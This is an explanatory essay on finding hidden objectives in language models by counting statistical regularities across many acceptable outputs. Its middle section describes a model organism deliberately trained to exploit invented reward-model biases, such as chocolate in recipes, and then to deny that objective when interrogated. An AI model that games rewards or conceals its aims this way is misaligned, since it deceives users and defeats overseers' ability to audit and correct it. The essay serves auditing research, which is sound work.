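# Detecting hidden objectives from statistical regularities across many valid outputs

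## How free choices can carry a hidden objective

Most requests to large language models have many acceptable answers. A model can write a good recipe, cover letter or short program in thousands of ways, and it produces one of them each time. If an aim that nobody asked for influences which one it produces, each answer may still look fine on its own, but over many answers some kinds will appear more often than they otherwise would. Researchers who look for such aims therefore collect many outputs and check whether one kind of answer is overrepresented.

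An assistant asked for an omelette recipe could give one with cheese and chives, one with mushrooms, a plain French one, or a sweet one with grated dark chocolate. Sweet omelettes are a real dish, so a user who gets the chocolate version may be surprised but can still cook it and eat it.

We can learn almost nothing about the model from that recipe alone. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an ordinary model puts chocolate in 1% of its omelettes and that a model that favours chocolate, for whatever reason, does so in 10%. Models that favour chocolate are presumably rare. If one model in ten thousand does, a single chocolate omelette raises the probability that the model favours chocolate to only about one in a thousand. With a thousand omelette recipes, the two models would be easy to tell apart, because the ordinary model should produce about ten with chocolate, give or take three or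 so, and the other about a hundred.

### Terms and a formal picture

A *valid output* is an answer that meets the stated request well enough to be accepted. A *free choice* is a feature of an output that the request leaves open, such as an optional ingredient or the software library that a program imports. The *baseline* is the rate or distribution of choices expected without the suspected objective. It is 1% in the example, but a defensible baseline is much harder to establish for a real model. A model shows a *regularity* when it makes a free choice one way more often than expected from the baseline. The *effect size* is the difference between the observed rate and the baseline, which is nine percentage points in the example.

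A *hidden objective* is an aim that steers a model's free choices and that either the user or the developer did not specify and does not know about. If a company trained its assistant to push the paid plan without telling its customers, the objective would be hidden from the customers but not from the company.

A little notation makes the relation between these terms clearer. Write $x$ for the request, $y$ for an answer, $S(x,y)$ for how well the answer does the task, and $\tau$ for the score at which a user would accept it. The valid outputs are

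$$V(x) = \{\, y : S(x,y) \ge \tau \,\}.$$

Everything in $V(x)$ is good enough, so the threshold does not settle which member the user gets. Some second function $g(x,y)$ has to. It may be something dull, like the habits of the text the model learned from, or it may be a hidden objective. One simple way to write its effect is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{g(x,y)}, \qquad y \in V(x),$$

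where $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities without the influence and $\pi$ gives the probabilities with it. Let $g$ equal a constant $c$ for recipes with chocolate and zero for the rest. The total probability of the chocolate recipes then grows by a factor $e^c$ relative to the others, so if $p_0$ and $p$ are the rates of chocolate before and after,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{c}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Multiplying the odds of a choice by eleven raises its probability from 1% to 10%. Every recipe still meets the threshold for acceptability, so a user who checks only whether each one meets it will not notice the change.

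The $\pi$ in the formula is meant literally. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software normally draws one at random, then repeats. The same request can therefore produce a different answer on each run, so an audit samples many answers and estimates how often a feature appears. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a study of whether training models to be consistent amplifies or suppresses their faults, defines such a rate in a way that also fits the omelette example. It draws prompts from a distribution, $x \sim \mathcal{D}$, sets an indicator $M(y)$ to 1 if the output $y$ has the feature and 0 otherwise, and takes the average of $M(y)$.

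The choice of $\mathcal{D}$ is easy to get wrong. Chocolate can appear as an ingredient only when someone asks for a recipe. The kind of request in which a regularity can appear is its *trigger condition*. If one prompt in fifty asks for a recipe, the nine-point difference shrinks to 0.18 points over the whole sample. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have many habits, including adding chocolate to recipes. To account for trigger conditions, they use one classifier to judge whether a habit could have appeared in an exchange and another to judge whether it did.

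Training does not correct such influences when they affect only free choices that the reward ignores. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word "slack" for the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. With little slack, a model that spoiled its recipes for the sake of chocolate would lose reward, and training would tend to correct it. But less slack makes no difference when the behaviour doesn't reduce reward. Carlsmith's example is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins, in environments where coins are the only gold things. A model that pursues gold things in general earns just as much reward there, so training has no reason to correct it.

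### Whether, what and why

An audit of this kind has to determine whether a regularity exists, what it is, and what causes it. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered, as in a case that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% from its pre-launch baseline, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which showed a regularity in the model's word choices.

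What the regularity was took longer to work out. After GPT-5.4, staff found that the creatures clustered among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, which works out at roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Still later the list grew to include raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

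To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, one reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score the versions with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. Nobody had intended this preference. An outsider with a million ChatGPT transcripts could have guessed the cause but not confirmed it, because the evidence was in the training records.

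Reward signals of this sort often come from a *reward model*, which scores another model's answers during training. Developers typically build it from human comparisons. People mark the better of two answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will mark. In reinforcement learning, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers can also use the scores only to select training examples. Sheshadri and colleagues, for instance, score several answers to each prompt, pair the two highest with the two lowest, and train the model to favour the better answer in each pair, a method called direct preference optimization.

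A reward model also gives different scores to answers that are equally good. If it scores the omelette with chocolate slightly higher, training pushes towards chocolate and nothing counteracts this. A feature that a reward model scores highly although it does not improve the answer is a *reward-model bias*. Such biases are fairly common. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to propose and refine candidate biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model with public weights, often favours responses with redundant spacing, which would not make anybody reject an answer.

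A small bias in the reward can have a large effect on a model's outputs. Many developers train models to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal result of this training follows the formula above, with $g$ equal to the reward divided by the penalty weight. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a reward bonus of 0.24 for chocolate is enough to produce the factor of eleven if the recipes otherwise score alike.

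### Errors, quirks and disclosed preferences

Several things can look like the work of a hidden objective in a single transcript. The simplest is an error that makes the output invalid, such as an omelette recipe that omits the eggs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, treats "execution errors" such as a wrong medication dosage as a separate risk from "misaligned goals". But what counts as an error depends on how strictly validity is defined, and a hidden objective can cause errors too. Chocolate in an omelette is a free choice, while chocolate in French onion soup is probably a mistake, and the same aim could produce both. An auditor who discards every invalid output may therefore lose the clearest cases of a hidden objective.

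A random quirk is an odd choice with no consistent direction. For example, one recipe might include cardamom and the next rose water, followed by fifty recipes with nothing unusual. A larger sample makes it easier to distinguish these quirks from a hidden objective, because they don't repeatedly favor the same kind of choice.

Consistency across outputs does not always come from an objective. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on task descriptions that left out information needed to pin down one correct program. The programs became 2.79 times as varied on average, but for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, all ten samples from a model behaved identically. The models had settled on one reading of the task, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they did so to serve an objective.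 To infer an objective, one would want to see the same tendency across many different requests, since identical answers to a single request mostly reflect that request.

A disclosed preference is a tendency that the developer has told people about. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference, and argues that a public target helps people tell a bug from a feature. Under the heading "No other objectives", the *Model Spec* bars the model from pursuing goals of its own, with revenue or upselling for OpenAI as the first example. It would be a violation, for instance, to tell a user on the free plan to upgrade when that user is short of money and mostly needs quick coding hints. But OpenAI accepts that a paid plan is sometimes the best fit, so a single recommendation to upgrade can usually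 be defended. To catch a model that favours upgrades, an auditor would need to measure how often it recommends them across many users whose needs are known.

Two cases are hard to classify under these definitions. In the first, a coding model always picks the most popular library. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) documents a milder version: of the tasks for which models import NumPy, Python's standard package for numerical arrays, 35–45% have a reference solution that does without it. Since those tasks can be done without NumPy, importing it was a free choice, though not necessarily a wrong one. Always picking the popular library is a regularity if the baseline treats all adequate libraries as equally likely. It is also one, by a smaller margin, if the baseline is what human programmers use, since some of them use something else. A hidden objective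 is much harder to establish, because the popular library is also the one that appears most often in the training text. A model that merely repeats frequent patterns would make the same imports as one that aims to promote NumPy, so the cause of the regularity is unknown.

The other case is a model that adds a safety warning to every answer, even an omelette recipe. The outputs are valid, and the warning is a free choice wherever the request does not call for one. Whether anything is hidden depends on what the developer has published. If the published rules call for warnings, this looks like a disclosed preference, although OpenAI points out that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. A simple check is to ask for an answer without a warning, since defaults in the *Model Spec* give way to an explicit instruction like that. If the warnings continue, the model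 may be following a rule that users cannot override, failing to follow the instruction, or doing something that no published rule covers. If the rules never mentioned warnings, a hidden objective is plausible, but so are other explanations, such as training on cautious text.

### Model organisms

An outsider can't look up the true cause in either of those cases, so they are poor tests of whether a detection method works. Researchers instead test methods on *model organisms*, models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. The flaw has to be hard enough to find, because models that confess freely are trivial to detect and poorly approximate concealed misalignment, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to recover biases about race, gender or age that the researchers had planted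 in clinical models. When the agent had no access to the models' internals, its success rose steeply with how often a model stated its bias (a correlation of 0.79). A method that does well on models that reveal their flaws may therefore do much worse on a model that doesn't. A more basic limit, which Carlsmith raises, is that studying planted flaws may leave open how often such flaws arise naturally.

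## A model trained to please reward-model biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was, an exercise they called an auditing game. In December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's open-weight model, and released their version with its training data. Anyone with enough hardware can now draw as many answers from it as they like and check their conclusions against the true objective.

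The model's objective is to write whatever reward models score highly, even where people would not want it. Marks and colleagues invented 52 reward-model biases, and the rebuilt model learned about them from the same documents as the original.

According to the invented list, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and they favor answers that recommend films or give a country's population in brackets. They also favor camelCase for Python variable names, although Python programmers conventionally use underscores, and answers about sport that ask which teams the user supports. They favor decimal places even in whole numbers, so the model may write that July has 31.0 days. About a dozen of the biases lead the model to leave things out, because reward models supposedly penalize items such as semicolons, the scientific names of plants, and advice to see a doctor.

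Many of these features are choices that leave an answer valid. A film tip at the end of an explanation of photosynthesis is a little odd, but the explanation is still valid. Some others can ruin an answer, as when someone describes stroke symptoms and the model doesn't tell them to get help.

### How the training works

Sheshadri and colleagues first taught Llama about the biases, in a stage they call mid-training. They trained it on synthetic documents that describe all 52 biases and attribute them to an invented Oxford study. The documents are plain text rather than chats, to imitate pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of writing before it is trained as an assistant.

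The second stage trained the model to act on what it had learned. The researchers took prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of chat conversations, and sampled six answers to each. For four of the six, they told the model that it was in reinforcement learning and should maximize its score, and they started its answer with a private plan to exploit the biases from the Oxford study. They kept only the finished answer, without the plan. The model wrote the other two answers without the instruction or the plan, and these usually exploited fewer biases.

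The reward came from the two classifiers for applicable and applied biases. If $A_i(x,y)$ and $B_i(x,y)$ are their verdicts on bias $i$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i A_i(x,y)\,B_i(x,y),$$

the number of biases that were both applicable and applied. Direct preference optimization on these scores then made the model more likely to exploit the biases without any instruction to do so. No actual reward model took part.

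The third stage taught the model to hide its objective. One of the 52 biases is that the fictional reward models give extremely low scores to any answer in which a model admits that flaws in training might affect its behaviour, so hiding the objective is another way to avoid low scores. The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write conversations designed to extract an admission, and trained the Llama model to prefer answers that concealed the objective over those that revealed it.

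The replication's documents describe 52 biases, but only 51 appear in its account of the second training stage. The researchers trained on 46 of those and held out 5. The missing one may be the bias against admissions, which has its own training stage.

### Measuring the use of each bias

Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the model acted on five of the 46 trained biases and all five held-out ones. For each bias, they had Claude write about 100 requests where the bias clearly applied. At each stage of training, they sampled one answer per request, and a language model judged whether the answer exploited the bias. The second stage raised the rate for both groups of biases, and the rate stayed up after the model had learned to conceal its objective.

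Claude was instructed to write questions where applying the bias would be obviously inappropriate. The examples for chocolate were sushi rice, Caesar salad dressing, French onion soup, a martini and authentic hummus. Chocolate in sushi rice spoils the recipe, so many of the responses this test counts are not valid outputs. This makes the responses easier to judge and keeps the baseline low, because an ordinary model would hardly ever add chocolate to such recipes. But the test doesn't measure how often the model chooses chocolate where it would be acceptable, such as in an omelette or a cake. That rate is probably at least as high, since the bias doesn't reduce quality there, though the measured rates can't confirm this.

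The baseline is much less obvious for biases that work by omission. Under its instructions, the judge counts such a bias as applied when a response lacks a feature one would normally expect. Ordinary models also leave out the scientific names of plants, and people can disagree about when to expect one. A high rate on one of these biases might mean very little unless a model without the objective scores much lower on the same requests.

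The measurement is also partly circular, because the researchers used the same classifier instructions to score the training answers and to judge the test answers. Part of the rise for trained biases could therefore come from the model learning what these particular classifiers accept. This is less of a concern for the five held-out biases, because the researchers removed every training example in which the classifiers found one of them applicable or applied. The model therefore got no direct practice at meeting the classifiers' criteria for those biases.

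### One aim or many habits

The rise in the held-out biases is some evidence that the model learned a shared aim rather than 46 separate habits. If the second stage had only taught separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes or decimals to numbers, there would be no particular reason for biases the model never practised to become more frequent. If training instead strengthened a general tendency to do what reward models supposedly like, the model could apply that tendency to any bias it knew about, including the held-out ones, which the first-stage documents describe.

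The result depended on the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the high-scoring answers. This again increased the model's use of the trained biases, but its use of the held-out biases fell below its level after mid-training. An auditor who tested only the trained biases would see an increase with either method and might conclude that both models had learned the same thing.

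The researchers suggest that an imperfect filter caused the difference. If the classifier for applicability missed some examples, the training data would still contain answers in which a held-out bias could have appeared and did not. A model that imitates those answers learns to leave the bias out. Direct preference optimization, with $y^+$ as the better answer of a pair and $y^-$ as the worse, tries to increase

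$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. If both answers leave out a held-out bias, the omission contributes about equally to both terms and mostly cancels. What remains is the contrast between exploiting biases and not exploiting them. The arithmetic is plausible, but this is an explanation after the fact, and it implies that the supervised model is not a clean example of a model with separate habits.

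The rise may also have occurred because the model learned to do whatever the documents described, with no particular regard for reward models. To test this, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, for instance for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that aims to please reward models should use more bullet points when the preference belongs to a reward model. For the public Llama model the difference was small, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For an earlier model organism built on Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence for a general aim is therefore noticeably weaker for the Llama model than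 for the Haiku one, and even in the Haiku model, this kind of generalization suggests an objective but does not prove one.

Some evidence from inside the model suggests that the habits share a mechanism. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. One of the 20 most active features activates when the model puts a population in brackets, adds a needless decimal, recommends a film or encourages people to vote. It also activates where the training documents mention the Oxford study. In the original Llama, however, it activates mainly on technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so its meaning is fairly loose. The feature may also accompany the habits without causing them.

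### Denials, and what a blind auditor would face

Asking the finished model about its objective does not work. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 100 automated interrogations at each stage of training, and after the third stage the model almost never mentioned reward-model biases, even when the interrogator knew the secret or wrote the first words of the model's answer. Before that stage, the model attributed its unrequested documentary tips to reward-model bias, but afterwards it called them valuable suggestions. It kept exploiting the biases, so its answers to ordinary requests contained evidence of the objective that was missing from its answers about itself.

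Two less direct methods also failed. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other has it continue a third-person text about an assistant that behaves strangely. Marks and colleagues had obtained information about the biases from 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second, but both rates were close to zero in the replication.

The people who measured the exploitation rates already had the list of biases, so their results don't show that counting outputs succeeds where questioning fails. They knew to ask for recipes and look for chocolate, and they gave the judge a description of what to find. A blind auditor knows neither the trigger condition nor the feature. If one conversation in fifty asks for a recipe, the auditor needs about 5,000 ordinary conversations to collect the 100 recipes that the researchers could request directly, and must still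 think of counting chocolate rather than garlic, sentence length or anything else that varies between recipes.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game on their model, and the techniques they tried involve either questioning it or examining its internals. None compares large samples of ordinary answers without a prior suspicion, so it remains unknown whether such a comparison would reveal the replicated model's objective. Anthropic's description of AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and are trained not to confess, gives some reason for caution. Automated auditors sometimes had useful evidence but failed to form a correct hypothesis from it.

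On the other hand, this model may be easier to catch than most because it has dozens of habits, some of them conspicuous. Someone who reads that July has 31.0 days will probably start to wonder about how the model writes numbers. *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks for differences in word probabilities after training, found "chocolate" among the revealing words in a model of this kind. A model with one mild preference would offer far fewer clues.

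### How realistic the biases are

Real reward models do have strange preferences, and some are almost as specific as the invented ones. Wang and colleagues searched for them by rewriting answers so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. For a feature $F$, they measured the average change in reward,

$$\Delta(F) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y_{\text{with }F}) - R(x,y_{\text{without }F})\right],$$

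and asked a separate language model which version was better. They called the feature a bias if $\Delta(F)$ was positive and the judge preferred the version with the feature less than half the time.

Wang and colleagues searched 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in 7 of them. One candidate was to end Python debugging help with "Hope this helps!". Another was to offer a silent or ASMR version of every TikTok video idea, which resembles the invented bias of adding chocolate to recipes. On new prompts, 10 of the 17 candidates were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. They also found that the reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of requests, so real biases can have trigger conditions, as the invented ones do.

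The most worrying preference they examined was for false information. When users asked about plausible events that had never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the version with those details only 15.6% of the time. Few people who knew the facts would count such an answer as valid, but a user who didn't know them might well accept it.

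Other reward models have other biases, and their direction is hard to guess. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. An older one showed the well-known tendency to favour long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that preference, penalized length instead. They could score a short wrong answer to a school maths problem above a correct but wordy one. An auditor who checked only for a preference for long answers would have missed this bias.

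Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer had this opening, the reward models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. The researchers reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and answer position by removing simple patterns from the reward models' internal activity. Sycophancy and a sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models were harder to remove. The preference for certain styles would also be hard for an auditor to detect, since there is no single word like "chocolate" to count. *RewardExplainer* (2026) likewise identified rather diffuse candidate biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language.

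A language model trained on a reward model's scores may not pick up a bias in the reward model. Wang and colleagues note that some of the features they found may be very far from anything the language model would write. In one batch of their tests, triple spaces between words raised the reward by 0.41. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier example, that bonus would multiply the odds of triple spacing by about 60, so a feature that began in 1% of answers would end up in about 38%. But if the starting model used triple spaces in one answer in a million, ideal training would raise that to only about 60 in a million, and in practice the model might never produce such an answer for the reward model to score.

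Other biases do end up in trained models, such as the goblins in OpenAI's models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a more serious example. Standard reinforcement learning made models more helpful, but it also made their responses differ more when only irrelevant demographic information changed, partly because the reward model reacted to that information. Some of these failures appeared only in open-ended answers, so existing tests with fixed answer options missed them.

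The least realistic part of the model organism is probably how it acquired its aim. In ordinary training a model can pick up a bias, as with the goblins, without any information about reward models. Many biases learned this way could remain unrelated habits. The model organism was first given a list of the biases and then trained to act on it, which makes a general aim much easier to acquire. Something similar could happen unplanned, because papers on the biases of real reward models are public and may enter the training data of later models. None of the experiments on real reward models tested whether a model would learn to exploit biases that way.

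## What a model's choices should be compared with

Suppose a coding assistant uses a particular charting library in 60% of the programs it writes to draw a chart. Whether that counts as a regularity depends on the baseline, and several baselines are reasonable. The table gives invented figures for five of them.

| Baseline | Expected rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal use of five suitable libraries | 20% | +40 points |
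| Human programmers | 45% | +15 points |
| Other developers' models | 58% | +2 points |
| The same model before its last training step | 35% | +25 points |
| The same model, with the same requests coming from a student instead of a company | 59% | +1 point |

The rows after the first two suggest a more ordinary explanation for the model's use of the library, though someone who saw only the first two might suspect the developer of promoting it. The last training step made the library more common, but other developers' models use it about as often, and the model's use of it hardly changes with who is asking. Perhaps several developers train on similar examples. Each baseline rules out only some explanations, so an auditor will usually want more than one.

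### Equal use of all options

The simplest baseline is a model that uses every suitable option equally often. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) applied this baseline to seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V2.5. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the results are out of date, but they are a good example of what this baseline can do.

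The researchers collected 30 scenarios in which a program would normally rely on an outside service or library, such as speech recognition, translation or payment processing. From these they built 17,014 prompts. Some were requests for a new program, and the rest supplied code that already used a service, with a request to debug it, translate it into Java or change it in some other way. Of the 610,715 responses, 591,083 contained code. Zhang and colleagues call these valid, although they did not run the programs. They identified the provider behind each program mainly from library names and web addresses.

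For the new programs, they measured how unevenly a model used the providers with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Let $n$ be the number of providers, $T$ the total number of answers and $x_i$ the number that use provider $i$, in order from the least used to the most used. The index adds up the differences between all pairs of providers and divides the sum by $nT$:

$$G = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i<j} (x_j - x_i).$$

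Take 100 answers and four providers. If each provider appears in 25 answers, the index is 0. If the counts are 5, 5, 10 and 80, the six differences are 0, 5, 75, 5, 75 and 70. They add up to 230, and dividing by $4\cdot100$ gives an index of 0.575. If one provider appears in all 100 answers, the index is 0.75. (The paper gives the maximum as 1, but the formula gives $1-1/n$, which only comes close to 1 when there are many providers.)

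The median index was 0.80. The most extreme case was DeepSeek-V2.5 on speech recognition, where 98.60% of its answers used Google's services and the index reached 0.94. Chance can't explain values this high. With roughly 95 answers per model and scenario, a model that chose at random among 20 providers would get an index of about 0.24.

So this baseline can establish little more than that the models did not choose evenly. Services differ in quality, price and documentation, and a human expert who always used the best one would also have a very high index. The index also depends on which providers are counted. Zhang and colleagues counted every provider that any of the seven models used in a scenario. A model that divides its answers evenly among four providers has an index of 0 if those are the only ones counted, but 0.5 if the other models used four more. The index is the same whether the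 favourite is Google or Amazon, so testing for a preference for a particular provider requires counting that provider separately.

The prompts that came with code allow a firmer comparison, because the user has already chosen a service and the expected rate of replacement is zero. The models replaced the service in about 2% of these responses. The study began when one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool, and the model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. Fifty people with experience in software or computing research judged a sample of the altered programs, and they rated the answer acceptable in 87% of their votes.

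### Human and market frequencies

A more realistic baseline is how often people choose each option. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for cloud hosting, where Amazon had 32% of the market and Microsoft Azure 23%, according to a market report. Amazon's services appeared in over 30% of the models' programs, which is close to its market share. Azure appeared in only 2%, which looks very odd given its share.

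A gap like the one for Azure shows that the models were not simply reproducing market share. They may still have been reproducing patterns in their training text, since a provider's market share can differ from its share of the example code on the web. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the training data and describe their use of market reports as a best-effort guess. The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results, because the requests for new programs asked for code that "uses open-source services", a requirement that most companies renting cloud servers don't have.

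A more basic difficulty is that human frequencies describe the choices of many people, while a model answers one person at a time. If 45% of programmers use the most popular library, a model that recommends it to everyone has a rate of 100%. Each recommendation is reasonable, but the model's choices are far more uniform than those of the people it learned from. A rate above the human one therefore shows that the model exaggerates a common choice, which it might do for many reasons.

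Models also never choose some popular options. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave open-ended requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recorded the main tool in each answer. The agent never chose Redux, a well-known tool for managing the state of a web page, as the main tool in 88 answers about state management, although it mentioned Redux 23 times. It chose GitHub Actions as the main tool in 152 of 162 answers about automated testing and release. Ong and Vikati warn that they cannot tell whether a frequent choice is a better tool or just more common in the training data.

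### Why models repeat themselves

Models give very uniform answers even when nobody has anything to gain from a particular answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "hammer" 95% of those about tools. When asked only to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers.

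Parikh compared the models' answers with psychologists' records of which examples people name for a category, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared. The one-word limit did not cause this pattern, at least for trees, because "oak" still came first in 95% of replies when the models could write as much as they liked. A high rate in one category tells us very little about a model's aims, since the 105 models almost certainly do not all have a hidden objective to promote oaks.

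Word frequency explains only part of the pattern in the models' answers. Within a category, more common words tended to appear more often, but the top answer was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more frequent in ordinary text than "carrot", but it made up just 4 of 828 answers about vegetables. The top answers averaged 63% of the total, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency. How often people write a word when naming an example might predict the answers better than how often they write it overall, but Parikh did not measure that.

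A modest preference can also grow during training or sampling. Suppose a model would say oak 50% of the time, maple 30% and pine 20%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one gives oak 66%, maple 24% and pine 11%. Squaring again raises oak to 87%. Sampling software does this when someone lowers its "temperature" setting, which makes likely words likelier. Training can have a similar effect if its examples or rewards slightly favour the typical answer, because a small constant bonus multiplies the odds, as with the chocolate omelettes.

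Longer texts show the same habit. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), an analysis of 1.1 million poems by 16 models, found that the models overuse a small set of stock words, opening phrases and rhymes. It also found a long tail of much more varied writing, and a distinctive vocabulary for each model. Differences in word choice between two models are therefore normal, and an auditor who compares enough words will always find some.

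It is harder to say how similar the models are to each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and looked for the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would tend to come from one if each model wrote in its own way.

That study also measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and treated a similarity above 0.8 between two answers as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is far too low. Two metaphors about time share a topic and a form, so they will score as similar even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. The researchers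 found that 20–32% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even though the two answers expressed different ideas.

Some convergence remained under the stricter comparison. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But they point out that nobody collected human answers to the same requests. People might well compare time to a river often too.

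### Other developers' models

All models are repetitive, so it makes sense to compare a suspicious model with others. This removes the patterns they share and leaves those specific to one model.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Google was the most frequent top choice for all seven models, in 27% to 43% of the scenarios. Google's services appeared in more than 78% of the speech recognition programs and more than 89% of the translation programs. If Google had trained its own model to promote its products, we would expect the preference in Gemini but not in models from OpenAI, Meta or Alibaba, which compete with Google. A shared cause is much more likely than all of these companies secretly deciding to promote a competitor. The most obvious candidate is training data, because developers draw on much of the same public code and documentation. Google's services may also be easier to use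 in a short program, or some of the models may have learned from the outputs of others.

Part of Google's lead also comes from the choice of scenarios. Google had a suitable service in 28 of the 30, while Amazon had one in 20 and Microsoft in 18. In the 15 scenarios where all three had one, most of the models favoured Amazon. Only Gemini and Meta's Llama favoured Google over Amazon, and Gemini used Google up to 2.43 times as often. So Gemini seems to have had a preference for its developer's services beyond the one that all the models shared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Google may have added good examples of its own services to the training data, with or without meaning to influence the model. But Llama also favoured Google, and Meta has no obvious reason to promote Google, so such a preference can arise without a commercial motive.

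A more recent study from Amplifying, which surveys the tools that coding agents recommend, found differences that do correspond to ownership. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) gave the same requests to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. It used 60 prompts that named no tools, in 12 categories, with five small software projects and three runs of each combination, producing 1,470 responses, half from each agent.

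The agents had the same favourite in seven categories. In six of those it was to write the feature from scratch instead of using an existing product. Two of the differences attracted attention because of who owns the products:

| Tool | Owner | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig, for switching features on and off and running experiments | OpenAI | 20 of 75 (27%) | 0 of 75 |
| Bun, for running JavaScript programs | Anthropic | 4 of 30 (13%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

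According to the slides for Amplifying's study *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), OpenAI paid $1.1 billion for Statsig and Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025. Each agent recommended its own company's product much more often than the other agent did. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 21 of its 75 answers and Codex mentioned Bun in 22 of 30, so unfamiliarity with the other company's product does not explain the difference.

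But the agents also disagree about products that neither company is said to own. Codex recommended Cloudflare Workers, a service for running code close to users, in 49% of the relevant answers, compared with 9% for Claude Code. Claude Code chose Twilio for text messages and notifications in 59% of answers, compared with 25% for Codex. Both gaps are larger than the 27-point gap for Statsig, so a gap of that size is fairly ordinary between these two agents. The 50-point gap for Bun is the largest in the study.

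A comparison between two agents also can't show which one is unusual. If a third company's agent recommended Bun 60% of the time, Codex would be the unusual one. Ong cautions that the data show no motive or mechanism, and that differences in documentation, training data or default instructions could produce the same pattern.

The samples are also fairly small. According to Amplifying, each agent gave 75 answers per category on feature flags, search, messaging, secret management and access control; 60 on images, rate limiting, scheduled tasks and logs; 45 on content management and edge computing; and 30 on JavaScript runtimes. Each category had only five phrasings, so the 30 runtime answers come from ten distinct situations (five phrasings in each of two projects), each run three times. Repeating a request is less informative than making a new one, because a model that chooses Bun once will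 probably choose it again in the same situation.

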